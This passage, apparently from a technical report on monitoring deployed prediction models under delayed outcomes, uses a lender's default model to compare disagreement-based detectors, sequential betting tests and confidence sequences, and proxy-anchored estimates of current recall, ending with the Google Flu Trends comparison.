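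When two models perform almost equally well, it still takes many true outcomes to tell which is better. In a comparison of two versions on brightened and compressed photographs, checking 75 randomly chosen outcomes still left a 24–39% chance of picking the worse one. If the checked cases are unrepresentative enough to favour the worse version, checking more of them makes picking it more likely.

PORTAL also had a failure that matters for any monitor based on disagreement. In one simulation, the team reversed which outcomes went with which predictions but kept the predictions the same, so the pattern of disagreement didn't change. PORTAL kept relying on its old evidence and collected no new outcomes, and its accuracy fell from 72% to 23%. Gradually discounting the old evidence brought accuracy back up to 68%. The team therefore recommends collecting a few outcomes regularly, even when the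 choice seems settled.

Disputed cases also show which model has the higher recall, because it's the one that flagged more of the disputed defaulters. They don't always settle which has the higher F1 score. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*, give an example with ten cases, four of them positive. Model A flags six cases and model B flags three of those six. One of the three disputed cases is positive, so B is more accurate by ten points. The F1 ranking depends on where the other three positives are:

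| Other three positives | F1 of A | F1 of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged by both models | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Flagged by neither | 0.20 | 0.00 |

They then compared 3,200 pairs of classifiers on batches of 500 cases. Checking every disputed case took 55 outcomes on average. In 79% of comparisons, that was enough to guarantee a choice within 0.01 of the better F1 score. Guaranteeing this in every comparison meant checking some agreed cases too, which raised the average to 75 outcomes. Establishing the exact ranking took 121 on average. If both models flag the same number of cases, the disputed cases are enough to determine the F1 ranking, so the lender could set each model's threshold to flag 960 loans.

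### Disagreement between retrained copies

Several researchers have tried to estimate a single model's error rate from how often two models disagree. If two models each have an error rate of 8%, they could disagree on 0% to 16% of cases. Nakkiran and Bansal found in 2020 that models trained on separate samples usually disagreed about as often as each was wrong. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found nearly the same when they trained two copies of an image classifier on identical data and changed only the random starting values or the order of the images. The error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate.

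Two copies of a model provably disagree as often, on average, as one copy is wrong if the copies are calibrated as a group, meaning that the share of copies predicting an outcome matches how often it happens. Suppose 10% of copies predict that a certain kind of borrower will default, and 10% of such borrowers do. A randomly chosen copy is wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. Two randomly chosen copies disagree with the same probability, because the second copy has the same 10% chance of predicting default as the borrower has of defaulting.

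The lender's flags don't meet this condition. The lender flags 9.6% of borrowers, although only 4% default, because it flags anyone with a default risk of 10% or more. Retrained copies of the model might agree on nearly all of the 960 flagged loans, even though 720 of them will be repaid. Their disagreement rate would then be far below the true error rate.

Even if a group of networks was once well calibrated, the operator has to know that it still is. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this makes the method circular, because checking calibration on new data requires the outcomes that the method was supposed to replace. They also found that calibration gets worse as the networks disagree more, so the estimate becomes less reliable just when the operator needs it most.

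In *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), Baek, Jiang and colleagues estimated accuracy without requiring disagreement to equal error. They tested hundreds of image classifiers on old and new data. The line relating pairs' agreement on old data to their agreement on new data was often the same as the line for accuracy. For example, if pairs that agree on 90% of old images agree on 80% of new ones, a classifier that labels 90% of old images correctly should label 80% of new ones correctly. Where this pattern held, the estimates were off by an average of two percentage points or less.

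An operator can check part of this condition without outcomes by plotting the agreement rates of many pairs of models. These rates lay almost exactly on a line for satellite images. For cancer slides from a new hospital and photographs from wildlife cameras, neither agreement nor accuracy followed a line. The agreement and accuracy lines matched only for neural networks. With linear models and random forests, agreement sometimes followed a line, but a different one from accuracy. The many lenders that use such models couldn't estimate accuracy from the agreement line.

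### Models trained to disagree

Similar models may agree simply because they learned the same things. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, instead train a second model, the critic, to agree with the deployed model on old cases and disagree with it as much as possible on new ones. If even this critic can't find much to dispute, the deployed model is probably still accurate. Their upper bound is:

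new error ≤ old error + (disagreement on new cases − disagreement on old cases) + sampling allowance

Suppose the lender's critic disagrees with the model on 2% of old loans and 9% of new ones. With 10,000 loans in each group and 95% confidence, the sampling allowance is 2.7 points. The model's error rate is then at most 8.8% + 7% + 2.7% = 18.5%.

The bound assumes that the true outcomes disagree with the model's predictions no more than the critic does. Rosenfeld and Garg found that this was almost always true in their tests on images, even when accuracy had dropped by as much as 70%. The assumption fails when the inputs stay the same and the outcomes change. In world B, described earlier, 400 more unflagged borrowers default, and the error rate rises to 12.8%. But the new applications look just like the old ones, so no critic can disagree with the model much more on one group than on the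 other. The bound stays near 8.8% + 2.7% = 11.5%, below the actual error rate.

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduced Detectron, which raises an alarm if models trained to disagree can do so on more of the new cases than of comparable old ones. Each check needs the original training data and a new round of training. The training can be slow for a large model, and supplying the data can be difficult for a hospital that may not keep patients' records on the monitoring system.

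### Disagreement without retraining

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, designed D3M to avoid both requirements. It uses a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each case instead of a single score:

1. Train the network on old cases with known outcomes.
2. Take a random batch of old cases that were not used in training, say 200. Draw 5,000 alternative sets of predictions from the plausible scores, and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the network's usual predictions.
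3. Repeat step 2 for 1,000 batches, to learn how much this maximum varies when nothing has changed.
4. Collect a batch of new cases of the same size and calculate its maximum in the same way.
5. Raise an alarm if the new maximum is higher than 90% of the old ones.

By design, about one unchanged batch in ten sets off a false alarm. The table shows, as percentages, how often D3M and Detectron detected three changes that had made a model worse. Nguyen and colleagues give Detectron's rates only for the smaller batches, but report that it also detected all three changes in larger ones.

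| Change | Method | 10 cases | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart disease, other hospitals | D3M | 38 | 25 | 69 | 93 | 99 |
| | Detectron | 24 | 57 | 82 | | |
| Everyday photographs, newly collected | D3M | 40 | 45 | 74 | 91 | 99 |
| | Detectron | 37 | 54 | 83 | | |
| Cancer slides, another hospital | D3M | 89 | 93 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| | Detectron | 97 | 100 | 96 | | |

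D3M was less dependable than these averages suggest. On batches of 50 heart patients, its detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between training runs. The team also kept training until ten runs had a false-alarm rate below 10% on unchanged data, and counted only those ten. A hospital could apply the same filter before using the monitor. But the team also chose D3M's settings partly by how well they detected deterioration, which a hospital couldn't measure before its own model had failed.

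The test closest to the lender's problem used a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die within 14 days, built from the records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals. Nguyen and colleagues trained it on patients admitted up to mid-2017 and monitored it in half-year periods from 2018 to 2021. Its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms with a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. They then trained a model only on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died, and tested it on batches with a growing share of patients over 85, of whom 7.8% died. Performance fell clearly, and D3M detected the change about as often as the best other methods. The team reports the alarm rates for both tests only as graphs.

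D3M raised no alarms during four years of harmless change, which is useful because people soon ignore a monitor that reacts to every drift. The age test was easier, because a simple check of patients' ages would have caught the same change. Neither test showed whether D3M can detect concept drift.

The theoretical guarantee assumes no concept drift and applies only to models with two possible outcomes. It also applies to an ideal version of D3M that searches every alternative model with a low error rate on old data. In practice, D3M samples these alternatives and may miss the most important one.

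Even the ideal version can fail, because it uses only the maximum disagreement rate. Suppose one alternative model disagrees with the deployed one on 5% of old cases and 9% of new ones, while another disagrees on 12% of old cases and 6% of new ones. The first model's increase is a warning sign, but the maximum has fallen from 12% to 9%, so there is no alarm. Nguyen and colleagues prove that in this situation the detection rate is about as low as the false-alarm rate, however many cases the monitor collects. A more accurate deployed model makes the problem less likely, because fewer alternatives can perform as well on old data and still disagree with it.

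### Comparing the model with an outside one

All these methods use models trained on the same set of old data. FRAP, the method in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, adds a general-purpose model trained on a large collection of captioned images. It first rescales the general-purpose model's confidence to match the deployed model's. It then mixes the two models' predictions, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident about an image, and scores how well the deployed model agrees with the mixture. If the score is below a threshold, FRAP counts the deployed model's prediction as wrong. It sets the threshold so that the estimated error rate on old data is correct.

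Across 18 image datasets, the average error in the estimated error rate was:

| Method | Average error, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Disagreement between retrained copies | 14.9 |
| Outside model's answers treated as the truth | 10.3 |
| Thresholded confidence | 8.5 |
| FRAP with a random outside model | 8.1 |
| Best earlier method | 6.7 |
| FRAP | 6.5 |

FRAP was best on only six of the 18 datasets. On handwritten digits it was off by 12.4 points, while averaging the model's confidence was off by 2.0.

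Replacing the outside model's predictions with noise raised the average error by only 1.6 points, and this random version was still slightly better than thresholded confidence. Much of FRAP's advantage over plain disagreement therefore seems to come from the deployed model's own confidence and the threshold, and less from the outside model's knowledge.

No general-purpose model has much information about a particular lender's borrowers. The closest substitute is probably a credit bureau's score, which uses data on the customers of many lenders. It still would not reflect a change that has yet to appear in anyone's credit file.

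### Running a challenger

A challenger is a second model that runs in the background on the same cases as the deployed one, without affecting decisions. It's most useful when it uses different information from the deployed model. Suppose the lender's model uses credit bureau files and its challenger uses bank transactions. If the bureau starts sending blank files, the deployed model's predictions change, the challenger's don't, and disagreement might jump from 3% to 12% within a day. If both models used the bureau file, they might make similar errors, and disagreement might not rise. But a challenger without the bureau file may be less accurate and disagree more from the start, which makes small changes in disagreement harder to notice.

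For text, Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measure disagreement by running one language model's answer through a second model and checking how low a probability it assigns to the words. The second model doesn't need to generate its own answer. They aim to catch answers that are confident but wrong, which the first model's own uncertainty can't reveal.

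Refitting a challenger can raise disagreement even when the borrowers haven't changed. Jiang and colleagues found that a neural network's predictions can change a lot between versions, which engineers call "churn", when only the random seed is different. Suppose the lender refits its challenger on 1 January 2027, and disagreement rises from 3% in December to 5% in January. To check whether the refit caused the rise, the lender can run the new challenger on December's loans as well. If it disagrees with the deployed model on 5% of those too, the rise came from the refit and not from a change in borrowers.

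The lender can then use 5% as its new baseline. It should keep the original figures for earlier months and replay the monitor using only those, to avoid look-ahead leakage.

Some of the extra disagreement may be informative, since the new challenger was trained on more recent loans. To find out, the lender could retrain several copies of the old challenger on its old data with different random seeds. If the copies also disagree with the deployed model on about 5% of loans, the rise is just churn. If they stay near 3%, the newer outcomes have changed what the challenger learned, perhaps because the link between inputs and default has shifted. But the newest of those outcomes are for loans from November 2025, so the evidence is still about borrowers from more than a year ago.

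Early defaults can provide more recent evidence. Suppose that in the August 2026 cohort, the challenger alone flagged 150 loans and the deployed model alone flagged another 150. By the end of December, 12 borrowers in the first group and 3 in the second have defaulted. If the two groups were equally risky, a split at least this uneven would happen less than 4% of the time. The challenger probably detects some risk that the deployed model misses, at least among borrowers who default quickly.

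## When does a fall in measured performance justify an alarm?

The 12-to-3 split among early defaulters is reasonable evidence if the lender checks only once. But a monitor runs a check like this every month, or daily if outcomes arrive quickly, and each check is another chance of a false alarm.

Suppose the lender tests each matured monthly cohort for a fall in recall, at a 5% false-alarm rate. If the model never changes and the cohorts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in two years is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. A card company that tested each day's payments in the same way would reach 95% in about two months. Testing the average of all results since launch doesn't solve the problem, because even a stable model's average is certain to cross an ordinary 5% limit eventually.

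Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated 1,000 sequences of outcomes and recalculated an ordinary 90% lower bound as the data came in. Before long, the bound had been wrong at least once in more than 10% of the sequences. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, simulated 36 monthly checks of a mortgage model. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value in all 36 months in only 14–18% of the simulations, close to the 16% (0.95³⁶) expected if the months were independent.

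Overlapping windows make successive readings dependent. If the lender averages nine cohorts and updates the average monthly, each reading shares eight cohorts with the one before, and the correlation between the two readings is about 0.89. One cohort that does badly by chance lowers nine readings in a row. Three low readings in a row may therefore be little more evidence of a real decline than one, and a false alarm can last for months.

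The simplest remedy is to divide the acceptable false-alarm chance among the checks. For 36 checks, the lender would allow each one 5%/36, or 0.14%. This works well over a short, fixed period. In Xu's simulations, intervals corrected this way were only about 4% wider after 36 months than those from the betting method described below. When monitoring has no fixed end, the lender has to give later checks smaller and smaller shares. After 240 months, the betting intervals were about 30% narrower than intervals built that way.

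### Betting against the model

Suppose the lender claims that its model misses no more than 40% of defaulters. A sceptic starts with $1 and bets on each defaulter in a matured cohort in turn. The sceptic's money grows by 30% if the model missed the defaulter and shrinks by 20% if the model flagged them. The bet is fair if the miss rate is exactly 40%, because 0.4 × 1.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 1.

If the model misses four of the first ten defaulters, the sceptic has $0.75 left. If it misses seven, the sceptic has $3.21. In general:

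money after t defaulters = (1 + λ(Z₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λ(Zₜ − m))

Here m is the claimed miss rate, Zᵢ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet, 0.5 in this example. The sceptic may change λ after seeing past results, but must choose it before seeing the next one.

By Ville's inequality, if the claim is true, the chance that the sceptic's $1 ever grows to $20 is at most 1/20, however long the betting goes on. If a sceptic who planned to stop at $20 reached it more than 5% of the time, they would end with more than 0.05 × $20 = $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game where nobody can go into debt. The lender can therefore check the sceptic's money every day and raise an alarm if it reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

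Statisticians call the sceptic's money an e-value. It is never negative and averages at most 1 if the claim is true, so a large e-value is evidence against the claim.

To build a confidence sequence, the lender runs many of these bets at once, one against each possible miss rate. When a sceptic reaches $20, the lender rules out the rate that sceptic bet against. The lowest rate not ruled out is a lower bound on the true miss rate, and with 95% probability it is correct at every moment. An ordinary bound is usually tighter on any one day, but its 95% reliability holds only on a day chosen in advance.

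### An alarm with a tolerance

Podkopaev and Ramdas use these bounds to test whether a model has become worse by more than a chosen amount. They raise an alarm when:

lower bound on current risk > upper bound on original risk + tolerance

Risk means the average of any bounded loss, such as the error rate or the Brier score. The original risk is estimated from a fixed test set, so an ordinary confidence bound is enough. The current risk needs a confidence sequence because the monitor keeps recalculating it. A false alarm can occur only if at least one of the two bounds is wrong, so if each has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

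Suppose the lender's model missed 40% of 2,000 defaulters in its original test, which gives a standard upper bound of 43% on the miss rate. With a tolerance of five points, the lender raises an alarm once the lower bound on the current miss rate passes 48%. A lasting rise in the miss rate from 40% to 45% should almost never trigger the alarm, because the lender has chosen to tolerate a change of that size.

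This test uses the average risk since monitoring began as the current risk, so it responds slowly when performance changes late. If the model misses 40% of defaulters for 24 cohorts and 60% from then on, the average won't pass 48% until more than 16 bad cohorts have matured. The lender could start a new test with every cohort and raise an alarm when any test does. This reacts faster but gives a weaker guarantee against false alarms. With tests set at 5%, the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 months, and false alarms remain possible for as long as the lender keeps starting tests.

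The method also works when outcomes arrive late in batches. The lender would update the lower bound each time a cohort matures. Waiting for the outcomes delays a real alarm but doesn't cause false ones.

In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas gave a neural network batches of 50 handwritten digits, either clean or distorted, and tested whether its error rate had risen by more than ten percentage points. Over 50 runs with each kind of batch, only moving the digits within the image was consistently harmful, though to a person this was arguably the mildest distortion. In a test on photographs, only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently raised an alarm. The method can therefore avoid raising alarms over visible but harmless changes. Every batch came with its outcomes, so these experiments don't show how well the method works when outcomes arrive late.

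### When bad outcomes arrive first

The guarantee fails if the lender feeds in loan outcomes in the order they arrive. Suppose a sceptic doubts that the default rate is 4% and bets as if it were 8%. Each default doubles the sceptic's money, and each repayment reduces it by about 4%. The bets are fair if the true rate is 4%.

The first outcomes from any cohort are all defaults, because the lender can't confirm a repayment until month 13. After five defaults the sceptic has $32, and the lender raises an alarm about an ordinary cohort. If the sceptic had bet on the same 10,000 loans in order of application, the 9,600 repayments would have reduced the money to almost nothing. The bet is fair only if the next outcome has a 4% chance of being a default, and before month 13 that chance is 100%.

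Whole matured cohorts are safer because defaulters and repayers enter the calculation together. The lender should set the order of the loans beforehand, for example by application number.

Even with whole cohorts, the bets rely on the assumption that earlier results don't raise the next borrower's expected risk above the claimed rate. This assumption fails in a recession, because a run of defaults early in a cohort makes later defaults more likely.

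### How many loans, and which ones

Xu's study deals with one form of this problem in models that predict whether American borrowers will pay off their mortgages early, which many do when interest rates fall and they can refinance. It separates how many borrowers pay off their loans early from which ones do. The data come from Freddie Mac, a government-backed company that buys mortgages from lenders, and cover 1.3 million loans from 1999 to 2024, with monthly records through 2025.

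Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is a probability. The monitors assume that each month:

true log-odds = α + β × predicted log-odds

The level, α, rises or falls when every loan's odds of prepayment change by the same factor. The slope, β, describes how strongly the predictions separate prepaid loans from the rest. A calibrated model has α = 0 and β = 1.

Xu measures the slope without estimating the level by taking the number of prepayments as given and looking only at which loans prepaid. Suppose two loans have predicted odds of 1 to 10 and 1 to 50, and exactly one of them prepays. The chance that it was the first loan is 83% if the slope is 1 and 69% if the slope is 0.5. These chances stay the same if a fall in interest rates triples the odds for both loans, so a refinancing wave that raises every loan's odds by the same factor doesn't trigger the slope monitor.

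The lender could do the same with a matured cohort by taking the total of 400 defaults as given and looking only at which borrowers defaulted. A recession that doubled everyone's odds of default would set off the level monitor but not the slope monitor. A factory closure would affect some borrowers more than others, so it could change the slope.

Xu retrained one model every January and froze others at various dates. To avoid look-ahead leakage, the models used mortgage rates and unemployment from one month earlier and house prices from two months earlier. Xu used data from 2001 to 2003 to set the baseline and data from 2004 to 2015 for development, and left data from January 2016 to August 2025 unused until the analysis was fixed.

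### Most of the movement in monthly AUC

For each month, Xu kept the real loans and the real number of prepayments but redrew at random which loans had prepaid, using a fixed slope of 0.759. For the retrained model, the variance of AUC across these simulated months was 78% of the real variance in development and 70% in the later period. Chance and a changing mix of loans were therefore enough to produce most of the real variation in AUC, without any change in how the predictions related to prepayment.

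The remaining 22% and 30% don't measure how much the model changed. A fixed slope might explain everything, since the 95% intervals for the reproduced shares are 57% to 100% and 48% to 100%. The benchmark also fits some models badly. For the model frozen in 2015, the simulated AUC varied almost three times as much as the real AUC.

A dashboard that shows monthly AUC should therefore also show the range expected given that month's loans and number of events. A dip within that range is weak evidence that the model needs rebuilding. Xu also simulated twelve-year histories in which the spread of predicted risks changed, as it would in a real portfolio, but the slope did not. An AUC chart with customary industry thresholds raised a false alarm in at least 99.75% of these histories.

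Monthly estimates of the slope were more informative. For the retrained model, a fixed slope reproduced only 38% of the variance in these estimates during development and 47% later.

### What the mortgage alarms showed

Xu used three alarms. The level alarm tested for a change of more than about 10% in everyone's odds. The low-slope alarm tested whether the slope had fallen below 0.646, the lowest acceptable value. The slope-change alarm compared confidence sequences that started in different months and went off when no single slope could fit all of them.

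| Model | Monitored from | Level | Low slope | Slope change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained yearly | January 2004 | January 2004 | None | Up, January 2005 |
| Frozen in 2003 | January 2004 | January 2004 | None | Down, March 2005 |
| Retrained yearly | January 2016 | January 2018 | None | Up, August 2019 |
| Frozen in 2015 | January 2016 | January 2018 | None | Down, April 2018 |

After a level alarm, the team can adjust the overall predicted rate and keep the model. A low slope calls for a review of how the predictions relate to outcomes. The slope of the model frozen in 2015 changed but stayed above the limit, so the alarm justified a closer look rather than immediate replacement.

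The slope-change alarms are probably not due to chance. When Xu simulated a constant slope of 0.759 on the same loans, the rule raised an alarm in fewer than 7% of simulated histories for each of the four rows above. The direction of the alarms is harder to interpret. The retrained model's alarm in January 2005 coincided with its first refit under monitoring, and a refit can change the scale of the predictions. Its 2019 alarm indicated a rise in the slope, yet the average slope was slightly lower after the alarm than before.

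Some of the study's predictions failed. Before downloading the loan data, Xu predicted that a slope test would raise alarms for frozen models but not for the retrained one. The prediction held in the development period but not in the later one, when the planned test raised no alarm for the frozen model. The low-slope alarm in the table comes from a different test, which became the main one only after the results were known.

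Xu also predicted that the planned test would be at least twice as fast as the best alternative. But in simulations of a serious fall in slope, the planned test took a median of 45 months to raise an alarm, compared with 16 for a standard chart that adds up prediction errors. The chart also raised alarms in 81% of simulated histories in which only the level had changed, so a team that wants to know which kind of change has occurred may have to wait longer.

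### How long detection takes

Prepayments are known at the end of each month, so the mortgage study had almost no outcome delay. For the lender:

time to detection = outcome delay + time to gather evidence

Gomes and colleagues showed that late outcomes delay alarms, using an artificial stream of 100,000 cases that changed abruptly three times. Their detector tracked whether each prediction was right. It usually reacted soon after each change when outcomes were immediate, and about 10,000 cases later when outcomes were delayed by 10,000 cases. The model reset itself only after a detection, so with the delay its accuracy stayed below 50% for longer. Guessing would have scored about 50%.

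The mental-health simulation in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* shows the same pattern. It ran in steps of about 1.7 days and ended at step 20. The alarm first went off at step 6 when outcomes were instant and at step 10 when they arrived one week (four steps) late. With a delay of one month (18 steps) or one year (219 steps), the alarm was due at step 24 or step 225, after the simulation had ended.

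The alarm with instant outcomes also switched off at step 7 and didn't come back on until step 10. Each reading used only 500 cases and was compared with a fixed threshold, so chance could easily put it above or below.

The time to gather evidence depends on the size of the fall. If the sceptic chooses the best bet for the actual fall, the number of defaulters needed to turn $1 into $20 is roughly ln(20)/g, where g is the average growth in the logarithm of the money per defaulter. With 400 defaulters in each cohort, this gives:

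| Recall falls from 60% to | Defaulters needed | Matured cohorts | Months from change to alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 150 | 1 | 14 |
| 55% | 580 | 2 | 15 |
| 58% | 3,600 | 9 | 22 |

A real monitor would take somewhat longer, because nobody knows the size of the fall in advance. Even so, when the fall is large, nearly all the time before the alarm is spent waiting for outcomes, so the lender can set a stricter threshold without adding much delay. Waiting for $100 instead of $20 cuts the chance of a false alarm to 1% and requires about 230 defaulters for the largest fall in the table. One cohort still provides that many, so the alarm comes in the same month as it would at $20.

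Having more loans shortens the time needed to detect a problem once outcomes start arriving, but not the wait for those outcomes. In Xu's simulations, among the runs that detected that a slope of 0.9 was below 1, the median time to detect it was 26 months with 2,000 loans and two months with 50,000. Adding the lender's 13-month wait for outcomes would make those times 39 and 15 months.

### Sequential monitors that need no outcomes

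The only way to avoid the outcome delay is to monitor something other than outcomes. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) adapt Podkopaev and Ramdas's test by replacing the missing outcomes with a second model's estimates, made from the inputs, of how large the deployed model's error will be. They use old outcomes to choose a threshold that separates likely errors from the rest, then track how many new cases have estimates above it.

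Suppose the second model marked 5% of old loans as likely errors by the deployed model. These included actual errors, which made up 3% of all old loans, and loans marked by mistake, which made up 2%. If the second model now marks 9% of loans, and still marks no more than 2% by mistake, then at least 7% are errors. The more sensitive version of the test compares this 7% with the earlier 3%, after allowing for sampling error.

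The false-alarm guarantee depends on that condition, which nobody can check without outcomes. If the second model wrongly marked many loans made to students, the lender would get a false alarm. Concept drift that left the applications unchanged would cause no alarm.

The second model's error estimates don't have to be accurate. In tests on four datasets, Amoukou and colleagues found that these estimates explained only 10–26% of the variation in errors, yet the method detected 83% of harmful changes and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the estimates without a threshold detected 67% of harmful changes, and 41% of the alarms were false.

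A test of the method on American census data used real differences between states and years. The method detected 48% of harmful changes, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. Any increase in error counted as harmful, so some of the changes it missed may have been too small to matter. An alarm from the method is therefore worth investigating, but a lack of alarms is weak evidence that the model is sound.

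Another method, in *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020), also needs no outcomes but assumes a pure prevalence shift.

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, run two betting monitors side by side. One uses only the inputs. It ranks each new case by how unusual it is compared with earlier ones, and bets that the ranks will bunch together instead of spreading evenly. The main monitor ranks prediction errors, so it needs outcomes. When the input monitor detects a change, the main one starts to reweight old cases to resemble the new ones, as in importance weighting. The combination of alarms suggests a cause:

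| Input monitor | Main monitor | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | No alarm | Harmless input drift |
| Alarm | Alarm | Input drift too large to correct |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept drift |

The diagnosis is uncertain because input drift and concept drift can happen together. Errors in the estimated weights can also trigger an alarm from the main monitor, since its false-alarm guarantee depends on those weights being right.

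On medical-spending data, Prinster and colleagues' main monitor took about 115 cases to detect concept drift, compared with 475–537 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's basic test. Much of that advantage came from the basic test's long memory. When Prinster and colleagues compared versions of the two methods designed to detect a change at any time, they took 102 and 111 cases respectively. On bicycle-hire data, the two methods were about equally fast.

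Podkopaev and Ramdas had already tested an earlier, unweighted monitor of this kind and found two weaknesses. It didn't detect a harmful change that was present from the first day of monitoring, because it had no earlier cases to compare with. Its evidence of a change could also weaken as the changed cases became typical. Their own test avoids both problems by comparing current risk with a fixed original level.

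The input monitor could raise an alarm about the lender's December 2026 loans that same month, but the main monitor would have no outcomes for them until the end of January 2028. During those 13 months, the lender couldn't use *WATCH* to tell harmless input drift from harmful input drift, and neither monitor would detect concept drift that left the inputs unchanged.

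## How should the signals be combined into an estimate for today?

Besides an alarm for when the model gets worse, managers want to know roughly how well it works now. At the end of December 2026, the lender has a measured recall that is more than a year old and several newer signals that don't measure recall. It can combine them by starting from the measurement and adjusting it for the change in a proxy signal since then:

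R(now) = R(matured) + b × [proxy(now) − proxy(matured)]

R is a performance measure, such as recall. A proxy is any quantity available before outcomes arrive that gives some evidence about performance, such as a drift statistic, a disagreement rate like D3M's or an estimate from predicted probabilities. The number b is how much R tends to change when the proxy rises by one unit. Setting b to 0 ignores the proxy and repeats the last measurement of R. If R is recall and the proxy is an estimate of it, setting b to 1 assumes that recall has changed by the same amount as the proxy.

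Suppose the lender calculates an expected recall from the model's predicted probabilities. It got 68% for the November 2025 loans, whose realised recall turned out to be 60%, and it gets 62% for the December 2026 loans. With b = 0.5, the estimate for December is:

60% + 0.5 × (62% − 68%) = 57%

The formula uses only the change in the proxy, so a constant error cancels out. The proxy was eight points too high in November 2025, which does not affect the estimate if it is still eight points too high. If the error has grown since then, the increase does not cancel out.

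Both proxy values have to come from the same calculation and the same model. If the lender refitted the model in January 2026, it could run the new version on the November 2025 loans to get new starting figures for recall and the proxy, provided it left those loans out of training. It could also average recall over the three newest matured cohorts, which would reduce the sampling error from about five points to three. It would then have to average the proxy over the same cohorts.

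### Testing the proxy on past cohorts

Before relying on a proxy, the lender should replay the calculation for cohorts whose outcomes it now knows. When it made the November 2025 loans, its newest matured cohort was October 2024. The replay therefore starts from October 2024's recall and uses both proxy values as the lender would have calculated them at the time. These are the results of going back in steps of 13 months, with b fixed at 0.5 before the first test:

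| Loans made in | Last measured recall | Change in proxy, in points | Estimate | Realised recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2022 | 60% | −8 | 56% | 54% |
| September 2023 | 54% | +4 | 56% | 58% |
| October 2024 | 58% | −2 | 57% | 60% |
| November 2025 | 60% | +6 | 63% | 60% |
| December 2026 | 60% | −6 | 57% | Due January 2028 |

The anchored estimates were wrong by 2.5 points on average. Without the anchor, the proxy would have been wrong by 5.5 points, so anchoring helped. But repeating the last measured recall would have been wrong by only 3 points and closer in two of the four tests, so the lender has little evidence yet that the proxy is better than reusing the last measurement.

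The lender can't easily get more tests that don't overlap, because five years of loans with a 12-month horizon allow only about four. A chart of tests for each of 47 cohorts would look much more convincing than it should, because neighbouring tests share 12 of their 13 months. Even the four tests in the table aren't fully independent, because the last cohort in one is the starting point for the next.

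b is therefore poorly known. The best fit to the four tests is 0.5, but its 95% range runs from −0.4 to 1.4, which includes both ignoring the proxy (b = 0) and taking it at face value (b = 1). Leaving out the first test lowers the best fit to 0.2, and leaving out the last raises it to 0.7. With so few tests, it is probably better to choose a cautious b in advance than to fit one, and to show the estimates that other values would give. For December 2026, estimated recall would be 60% with b = 0 and 54% with b = 1.

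The past errors also provide an error range. If December 2026 is like the four earlier periods, there is a one-in-five chance that its error will be the largest of the five. The largest past error was 3 points, so 57% ± 3 points is roughly an 80% range. A 95% range calculated this way would need 19 tests, or more than 20 years of loans. A lender willing to assume that the errors follow a bell curve could calculate a 95% range of about ±7 points from the same four tests, or ±11 points if the lender had also used those tests to fit b.

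None of these ranges accounts for kinds of change that didn't occur in the four periods, such as concept drift that leaves the applications looking normal.

Using an earlier outcome allows more tests of the proxy. Recall among borrowers who default within three months takes only four months to measure, so the lender has had time for 17 tests since December 2020. Each test is noisier, because a normal cohort has only about 80 early defaulters. A proxy that follows early recall also may not follow recall over the full year. Splitting the loans by region adds tests too, but they aren't fully independent, since a recession would affect every region at once.

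The lender has too few tests to use many proxies. With four proxies and four tests, it could usually find values of b that reproduce every past result exactly, but those values would be almost useless for predicting the next cohort. It is safer to choose one proxy in advance, or a simple average of several, and keep the others as checks.

Partly known outcomes can supply a second estimate. Suppose the lender uses early defaults to project a recall of 52% for the August 2026 loans, with a typical error of six points, and the anchored estimate has a typical error of three points. If the lender thinks the August and December borrowers are alike and the two errors are unrelated, it can weight each estimate by one over its squared error. The anchored estimate then gets four times the weight, and the combined estimate is 56%.

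### Google Flu Trends

Flu surveillance has provided a much longer test of combining old outcomes with a new proxy. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) report what share of visits to doctors are for flu-like illness, typically about two weeks late. Google Flu Trends tried to estimate the current share from people's internet searches. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, compared its average error with those of two alternatives:

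| Method | Average error |
| --- | --- |
| Google's estimate | 0.486 |
| Projection from delayed CDC counts and the time of year | 0.311 |
| Both, with Google's recent errors | 0.232 |

Delayed CDC flu counts gave better projections than Google's fresh estimate, even when the counts were three weeks old. Combining the two reduced the error by a quarter compared with the delayed counts alone.

Google's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011, and in the 2012–2013 season they reached more than double the official figure. One week's error helped predict the next, so the combined model could correct much of the error, just as anchoring removes a constant error.

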